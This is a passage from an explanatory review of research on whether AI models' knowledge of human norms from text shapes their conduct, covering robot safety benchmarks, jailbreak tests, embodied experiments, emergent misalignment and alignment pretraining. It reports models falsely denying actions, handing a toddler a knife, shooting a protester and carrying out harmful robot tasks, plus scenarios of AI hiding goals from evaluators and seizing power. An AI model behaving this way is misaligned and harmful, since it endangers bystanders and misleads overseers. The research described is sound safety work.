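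*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* is about learning tasks one after another, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this, despite its title. A VLA might remember how to fold towels after learning to stack cups, even if its initial training as a robot controller erased much of what it knew about dinner guests.

This research mostly covers reasoning, image understanding and instruction following. If those abilities decline, social knowledge would probably decline too, but that is an inference. Even a VLA that kept its social knowledge might not use it when choosing movements.

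### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has put much of its effort into the part of the robot that reads and reasons. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested what they call semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense limits too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

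The ASIMOV benchmark is named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Some of its questions come from hospital injury reports, such as one about a man slicing carrots without the guard on his slicer. Others start from an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. For example, cutting a table leg with the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

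The same process produces rules against the bad instructions. The researchers combine these rules into a *constitution*, a list in ordinary language that goes at the start of the model's prompt. The model then judges whether an instruction breaks any rule. In one example, an instruction tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identifies the fire hazard, cites the relevant rule and proposes turning off the stove first.

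The model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically amending the rules raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, and tended to make its rules more general. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions worked better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised, because short ones depend more on the model being benign. They don't recommend one constitution for everyone, since laws and customs differ. For example, in some homes it is polite to clear each plate as soon as it is empty, while in others the robot should wait until everybody has finished.

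The written rules make values easier to inspect and change, but the 84.3% measures a model's judgement rather than a robot's conduct, because the benchmark's main question is whether an instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues note that a model can often answer the automatically generated picture questions without looking at the picture. For example, "grab the chainsaw and swing it around" is a bad idea in almost any room, whereas "pick up the plate" is bad only if someone is using it. The researchers therefore collected a smaller set of questions by hand, such as whether to put paper or a finger under an object in the picture. They also demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution.

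Later versions of the benchmark come closer to how robots operate. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports when a task is impossible and asks a person for help. Asking "Have you finished?" would be useful at Anna's table, because general knowledge about manners can't answer that question.

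*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026 and described it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. At the same time, the company released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. The headline result of 99.5% resistance came from Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 82% for the earlier reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and notes that the 99.5% score does not belong to Robotics 2.5.

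The failure rate therefore fell from 18% to 0.5%, a large improvement in refusing disguised commands. But the score is for a model that can refuse in words, not the new one that moves the arms. Refusing a malicious request also doesn't show much about how a robot treats bystanders during an innocent one, as when someone who means Anna no harm asks for a clear table.

### Judging a situation and acting in it

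Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this gap in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They described six everyday scenarios in text to the five latest generally available Claude models, then had the same models control a simulated robot in those scenarios.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they did much worse when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

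Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which could explain the mistake with the knife. Whoever writes a scenario picks out the relevant facts, so the model reads that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife. A robot has to pick those facts out of a stream of images while also working out where to go. Even someone who knows that toddlers shouldn't have knives can hand one over if they don't notice who is reaching for it.

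The researchers counted false denials in which the model at least suspected the truth, so poor perception doesn't excuse them. An honest robot could have said that it might have entered the office. In the first section's terms, Haiku may have failed to recognise that a norm applied, while Fable failed to adopt the norm. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in real homes. They do show that good answers to written questions are weak evidence about how a robot will behave.

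Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put language models in charge of a simulated delivery robot. The models received its camera images and had several tools, including a gun, but their only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. The researchers also staged a second scene, an assault on a member of the warehouse staff, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the assailant in two-thirds of its 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

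The second scene is a harder moral case because people disagree about when someone may use deadly force to protect a stranger. The first is much like the pharmacy queue, since a person stands between the robot and its task, except that it involves a weapon. All five models had learned from huge amounts of human text, which would have included many statements that shooting a protester is wrong. They still behaved very differently, which suggests that pretraining on human text does not ensure restraint, and that later training or other differences between the models matter a great deal.

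Tests on real robot arms have also produced few refusals. The organisation Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 control of two-armed robots and asked them to perform five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, of which 20 came from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, it gave each model each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time, and the other pairings of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

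The tasks in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) included stabbing a baby doll and mixing household chemicals. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so a model that recognised the doll could reasonably have gone ahead, but mixing bleach with the wrong chemical is dangerous however the model interprets the request. The 97% figure is consistent with 22 refusals in 300 trials only if it leaves out some trials, or if some models refused and then tried anyway.

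Sometimes the judgement itself is bad. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on decisions robots would have to make around people, such as how close to stand and what facial expression to show. It also covered rescue work and help in the home. The researchers based the harmful commands it tested partly on FBI reports of abuse involving technology, such as stalking with hidden trackers. The study builds on earlier work by Hundt and colleagues, who found that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races.

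King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* found that every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Those models are now more than two years old. Current Claude models give near-perfect written answers, which suggests that judgement has improved since, although the questions differed between the two studies. The finding about discrimination is especially relevant to the value of learning from text, because human writing teaches a model good manners along with opinions about who deserves them. A robot could therefore wait patiently for one diner and clear another's plate early.

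All these experiments with language models compare different models, or one model in different settings. None trains the same robot with and without language pretraining and compares how well each version follows norms. They can show that knowledge from text often fails to affect the robot's actions, but not how the robot would have behaved without it.

### Safety training for robot models

If knowledge from text doesn't reach the motors by itself, developers can train the robot's policy directly. The usual approach gives the robot a reward for finishing the task and a separate *cost* for unsafe events. Training then looks for the policy with

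the highest expected reward E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of a run and d is the limit. In practice, many methods turn the limit into a penalty and maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), raising λ when the cost is too high. Because the limit applies to an average, a robot that is careful in 99 runs and scalds somebody in the hundredth may still satisfy it.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off. It learns to estimate from camera images the set of situations in which the robot can still stay safe. Training aims for task reward inside that set and for recovery near its edge. Across five tests of navigation and object handling, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

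ShieldVLA's training draws on language knowledge through a judge, a vision-language model that scores scenes against a written list of criteria, so people don't have to label the costs by hand. In principle, the criteria could include "do not take food from someone who is eating", and the VLA would learn to avoid doing so even if it had lost its own knowledge of manners. As with the text-adventure classifiers, training doesn't penalise anything the judge misses. Much of this research also defines safety more narrowly. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, trains a VLA on video predicted by a learned world model and uses collision risk as the cost, so a robot could take Anna's plate without penalty if it touched nothing else.

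When robots plan in words, training can target the step where a plan goes wrong. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) reports that plans usually start well and become unsafe in the middle. At Anna's table, the robot can safely go to the table and take the empty glass, but reaching for the plate is a mistake. The paper's method, Safe-Align, trains on pairs of safe and unsafe plans and gives the steps before the first error a different weight, μ, from those after it. When μ is below 1, the model learns more from the step where the plans diverge than from the harmless steps they share.

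### Force, balance and manners

Until recently, research on robot safety was mainly about avoiding collisions and other hazards close to the robot, as Sermanet and colleagues point out. Text is a poor teacher of many of these skills. Suppose a robot holds a plate vertically between two fingertips, with friction alone keeping it from slipping. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = mg / (2μ),

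where m is the plate's mass, g is the strength of gravity and μ is now the coefficient of friction. For a plate of 0.3 kg and a coefficient of 0.5, that is about 2.9 newtons. If grease lowers the coefficient to 0.2, the robot needs about 7.4 newtons, two and a half times as much. A language model can supply the advice that greasy plates are slippery, but the robot has to measure or learn how slippery this one is, and has to adjust its grip before the plate falls. Practice in a simulator and touch sensors are much better sources for that, and the same goes for keeping a humanoid on its feet. A controller trained without any text has no disadvantage here.

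Practice of this kind won't teach the robot that Anna's plate is hers for now. It has to learn that from people, through text, demonstrations, a reward or a spoken sentence. Many situations require both kinds of knowledge. A robot that correctly chooses the empty glass may reach for it past Anna's face, at a speed that would be safe in an empty room. The Next Web reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts when people are nearby and waits until the area is clear. That protects Anna from the arm, but a robot that always did this could never clear a table with people sitting at it.

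Developers themselves are wary of relying on these systems. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robot models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That would presumably rule out collecting prescriptions from a pharmacy.

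## From knowing human values to acting on them

By 2023 language models could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, and alignment researchers disagreed about how much that achievement was worth.

### The dispute after GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. Barnett started from MIRI's older examples. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron. Barnett read these as warnings that it is hard to specify a goal without leaving out something important. OpenAI's GPT-4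 seemed to have overcome much of that difficulty, since it usually did what people meant.

Barnett distinguished understanding human values from identifying them, which means supplying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. A system might understand people perfectly but lie about what it knows or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements on request, so a programmer could use them in another program to measure how good an outcome is. Barnett therefore thought models were well on the way to solving value identification, but did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those outcomes or that alignment as a whole is easy.

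The MIRI researchers replied that Barnett had misread them. They said Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to predict well what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right things into its preferences. Yudkowsky said good predictions help with that only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Another reply was that a program that asks GPT-4 what's good is short, but so is one that phones a stranger to ask, which nobody thinks solves alignment. Soares added that the harder part of identifying values is finding goals that stay good when a powerful system pursues them as hard as it can. Sensible answers to moral dilemmas reveal little about which goals would.

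The comparison with a stranger on the phone understates what the models can do. In the Jiminy Cricket games, a text classifier rated roughly every action in a long training run, which no stranger could do, and this made the agent behave better. But the same experiment also supports Soares's argument, because the classifier missed much of the harm and a more capable agent would have found more of its mistakes. A function that matches human judgement on ordinary cases is useful, but it can still fail when an agent searches for the cases it gets wrong.

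Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say when asked what is good. The MIRI researchers often mean what people would endorse if they knew more and had reflected for a long time, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". Asking a model or a passer-by reveals the first kind, but the second may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet. A model that perfectly reproduced British opinion of the 1850s would do well by the first standard and presumably badly by the second. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky himself recommended building AI for limited tasks first, and that such systems need much less than ideal values.

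Evidence has largely settled whether models can judge ordinary cases, at least for American norms. Old essays and talks can show what MIRI's researchers believed in 2008 or 2017, but those beliefs don't affect how hard alignment is. Experiments can test whether a model's judgements remain accurate against an agent that gains from their errors. We can test the claim that a model doesn't "care" only if somebody says what a caring system would do differently. For example, we might say that a pharmacy robot cares about the queue if it waits its turn when nobody is watching, and keeps doing so after training that rewards speed.

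No experiment can directly score a model on ideal values, because nobody has the correct answers. Soares suggested an indirect test in which researchers would train a model only on text up to 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like extrapolated volition, but also called the test only loosely relevant.

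Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that their critics have no standard argument to respond to. Their charge of unfalsifiability is fair when people say that a model doesn't care but make no prediction. It is less fair to Soares's point about goals under pressure, which predicts failures that researchers can look for.

### Imitation and planning

Some people doubted that a language model's predictions can be clearly separated from its preferences. When GPT-4 predicts what a helpful person would write next, the predicted text is itself the help the user receives. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who is very pessimistic about future AI, explains in *Foom & Doom 2* why this is unusual.

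Pretraining makes each word that a person wrote more probable in its context, and the model later draws from those same probabilities when it writes. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". People don't learn to act this way. Hearing a neighbour talk helps you predict the neighbour's next word, but it doesn't make you say it. People copy each other when they want to, so they are more likely to take up skateboarding if somebody they admire does it than if somebody they despise does.

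A system that plans by RL is different again. In simplified form, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) · V(outcome),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. P is what the system has learned about the consequences of its actions, and V is how much it values each outcome, which comes from its past rewards. Watching or reading about people improves P but leaves V unchanged. In Byrnes's example, the system sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue and getting an ice cream a few minutes later. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and it learns something about what Ahmed wants. Neither fact gives it a reason to queue unless it already values ice cream.

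A pharmacy robot built this way could read every complaint about queue-jumpers and learn to predict very accurately when people will object. It would wait its turn if objections might stop it from getting the medicine, but it could use the same knowledge to push in when the staff weren't looking.

Byrnes estimates that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances. In the supporting example, which uses guessed numbers, a model might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything afterwards about 8, so the example supports a figure nearer 95%. But bits measure how much a probability has changed,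 not how much the change matters. About 8 bits are enough to pick out one possibility in 300, and some of those possibilities may involve very bad behaviour.

Byrnes also argues that further RL will dilute the influence of human text, and expects future AI to learn without imitation. Byrnes thinks that without a new idea about how to write its reward, such an AI would treat people as things to exploit and only pretend to be nice. The experiments with games support a milder version of this, since the boat in CoastRunners and the task-only agent at the road junction were indifferent to others but weren't scheming. Designers can also include other people in V, as the builders of the driving agents did with collisions. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle, but says nobody knows how to write such a reward for a general-purpose AI.

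### Choosing a character

Training a model to imitate people doesn't determine which people it will imitate. The internet contains the words of nurses, bullies, advice columnists and fictional murderers, and a model learns to continue text in all these voices. A *persona* is a character that a language model can produce, with its own typical aims and manners.

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting earlier writers with the idea. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. It may be a mistake to attribute goals to the language model, but we can predict what the Assistant will do from its personality,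 as we can with a character in a novel.

The account predicts that if developers train a model to give answer y to request x, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. Suppose the request is for code, and the answer contains a security hole that nobody asked for and that the Assistant doesn't mention. The figures in this table are invented.

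| Character | Probability before training | Chance of giving such an answer | Probability after one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 98% | 0.1% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 5% | 18% | 3% |
| Saboteur | 0.5% | 50% | 59% | 97% |

The saboteur starts out very unlikely, but it is far more likely than the other two characters to give these answers. A saboteur will also behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. If the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would hardly change how likely each character is.

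Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. They also prefer training a model to answer "I can't say" rather than "I don't know" when it has to keep something confidential, because the second answer would make the Assistant more like a character who lies.

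Some odd behaviour is easier to explain as something models learned from human writing. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips. No developer would have rewarded that goal, but it is a common example in writing about dangerous AI. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

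### What happens after narrow bad training

The strongest evidence for persona selection comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

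At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased after the bad training, tested the top 1,000, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the most powerful of these responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening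 it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the misaligned versions. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

RL could also bring out the bad character. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in a single subject, and in many cases it became misaligned more broadly. A reward is one number per answer and carries far less information than a written example, so this result suggests the model already had a bad character available. Some of the retrained models' written reasoning even referred to such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona.

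The change was easy to reverse on the team's tests. After the insecure-code training, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This is good news for developers, but it fits poorly with a literal reading of the Bayesian picture. With the invented numbers above, each insecure example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur rather than a careful helper by 500, while each secure example only halves them. Cancelling 6,000 insecure examples would therefore take about 54,000 secure ones. This suggests that training doesn't simply add up evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict Bayesian version too strong.

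In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features they selected had any such effect, but randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role instead cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

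They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters from human writing, but it doesn't prove that such pages created the features. Training on these pages also didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

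Question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same pages caused more misalignment. After training on them, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on similar pairs based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain doesn't do. The format could also explain the difference, because these models are set up to learn from questions and answers.

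To test more directly whether the structure exists before the bad training, Nadaf ran identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary post-trained model, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions representing the speaker's character. Continually removing those directions while training the model on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the character directions to the original model, without any bad training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

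However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method didn't separate the two. The directions also may not come from pretraining, because Nadaf's model had already been through post-training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly address this second problem. They used a model's activity on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards, and this worked with models that had only been pretrained.

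Nadaf's results also weaken the best argument that models respond to the intent behind the code. In this smaller model, insecure code produced between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code presented as teaching material produced between 4.5% and 8.0%. Betley's contrast between the two therefore doesn't hold for every model.

### How coherent the bad character is

If narrow training selected one consistent villain persona, the model should describe itself as a villain. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each copy 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that led to at least one harmful answer.

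| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Half of the models behaved badly and described themselves that way. The other half behaved about as badly but always identified with the aligned AI. When shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model recognised it as its own only 14% of the time. Asking a model whether it is aligned is clearly a poor test. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different data produce different personas. The result doesn't refute persona selection, because a villain who claims to be good is a familiar character, but an account that can explain both patterns after the fact doesn't predict which one will occur.

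*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training instead damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the answers it gives when playing other characters. If the Assistant still turned bad, selection would be the better explanation.

Some of what a model has learned about good conduct can survive later training on bad advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the retrained model towards honesty, using a direction found in the original model's activations, reduced that share to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the direction still worked but didn't undo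 all the damage.

These experiments show that text pretraining affects conduct as well as knowledge. A few thousand examples of bad code contain nothing about dictators or bank robbery, so the model must already have associated writing bad code with other bad behaviour. Such associations should help developers who train for good behaviour, because a model trained to be patient and honest in some situations will probably be kinder in others. But they also make it easier to give a model a bad character by similar means.

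An agent trained from random weights has no such characters to choose from. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from reward alone, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without any persona. If an agent is trained only on reward, good or bad behaviour learned in one task should be less likely to spread to others, though none of these experiments tested such an agent.

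### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. At the other, it is like a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, no character lies, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

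Some evidence counts against both extremes. Outside the usual chat format, Claude models mostly continue text as a purely pretrained model would, with no sign of a hidden agenda. However, Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message announcing the result of a coin flip. On heads, the model would get a harmless probability question, and on tails, it would have to write code for poisoning a city's water supply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained model underneath usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. The experiment can't show whether the Assistant's preferences had influenced the rest of the model's writing or the model had acquired preferences of its own.

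Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to the shoggoth picture. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that many strange internal drives could produce the behaviour that training rewards. An AI might sound kind because of drives that have nothing to do with kindness, and those drives could lead to terrible outcomes once the AI became more powerful or met new situations. They add that at least one of its many drives would probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so it would always have some use for more matter and energy.

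*If AIs are trained on human data ...*, a page on the book's website, answers the question of whether learning from people helps with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It gives the analogy of monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the whole of Shakespeare but still won't produce it.

The analogy shows that a huge improvement can be useless, but it doesn't show that this one is. If human values started out 300 bits away, learning from text might leave them 200 bits away, which would be hopeless, or only 12. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the remaining distance is short for ordinary good conduct, since about 120 examples were enough to restore it. But they provide almost no evidence about the distance to the target Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which is values that would stay good if a superintelligence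 pursued them without limit.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay replying to the book written shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts that the drives will be quite so strange. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have aimed their motives at it. A language model learns what "honest" and "harmless" mean early in its training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. Carlsmith also objects to counting every bizarre incident as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

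Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that current models quite plausibly have alien motives, but argues that they may be safe anyway. Image classifiers don't see as people do, and carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses. An AI with odd motives might also be reliable enough, as long as nobody needs it to run the world.

This depends on the kind of motive. An AI that wants a certain long-term future has a reason to seize power to bring it about, even if its values are perfect. Carlsmith grants that small errors in such an AI's values could be disastrous. He would instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain *actions*. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies. Similarly, an AI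 with a rule against resisting shutdown would let people shut it down, even though it could then follow no further instructions. Its reasons for rejecting such actions need not resemble a human conscience, as long as it does reject them in the situations that actually arise.

On this account, an AI that has some use for power may still not try to seize it, because its aversion to the necessary actions and the risk of failing could outweigh the benefit, especially if people have left it few opportunities. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that taking over would have almost no downside for it. The reply is therefore most convincing for AI of intermediate ability.

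AI systems could plausibly learn such refusals by imitating people. Human writing is full of characters who won't do certain things whatever the benefit, and if persona selection is right, post-training could pick one of them. But some useful AI systems will also have to pursue long-term results, which gives them a reason to work around any list of forbidden actions. Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI forbidden to lie will find something else harmful to do that doesn't technically involve lying. Similarly, a robot forbidden to push the old man might stand so close to him that he steps aside.

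Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that an AI could fake good behaviour. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with such motives might work, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down chances to seize power.

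## How the content of the training text changes behaviour

If a language model learns its characters from human writing, changing that writing should change how the model behaves. Testing this directly requires pretraining several models that differ only in their training text. That is expensive, so early experiments used tiny models and had modest aims.

### Marking bad text instead of deleting it

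In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a current chatbot. They wanted the models to write fewer insults, reveal less personal information and follow a style guide for computer code. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text on one of these aims. For insults, the program was a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments.

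The best method overall, *conditional training*, keeps the text that scores badly rather than deleting it. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, and the model learns to predict the sentence given its marker. To generate text, the model is prompted with the "good" marker.

Suppose 2% of sentences are insulting, and the classifier catches nine in ten of them with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 sentences, 18 get the "bad" marker, and two insults remain among the 982 marked "good". A model that imitates the "good" sentences will be insulting about 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. In the experiment, the average toxicity score fell by a similar factor, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

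Deleting the bad text also improved behaviour a lot, but it reduced general ability more for two of the three aims. Adding the markers later in training worked less well. For personal information (where lower scores are better), the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in the second half only, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better to teach good behaviour from the start than to let a model learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

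A program can detect an insult or untidy code in a single sentence, but it would have much more trouble scoring whether training on a sentence makes an AI more likely to resist shutdown.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Much of what people write about how AI behaves is alarming. Novelists describe machines that turn on their makers, and safety researchers describe in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text and then told in a prompt that it is an AI might predict that it will behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and reports the first controlled test of it.

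The study compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of longer, better-quality text in a stage called *midtraining*. Training one model costs about $35,000.

The baseline model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents about AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough on their own to remove a document. Others did so only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed a lot of harmless material, including a news story about a public meeting on military ethics.

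The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1% of the total. Each described an AI facing a high-stakes choice, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative. They included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

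The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from published material on AI safety. Each question offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

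| Model | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and reports of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and reports of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

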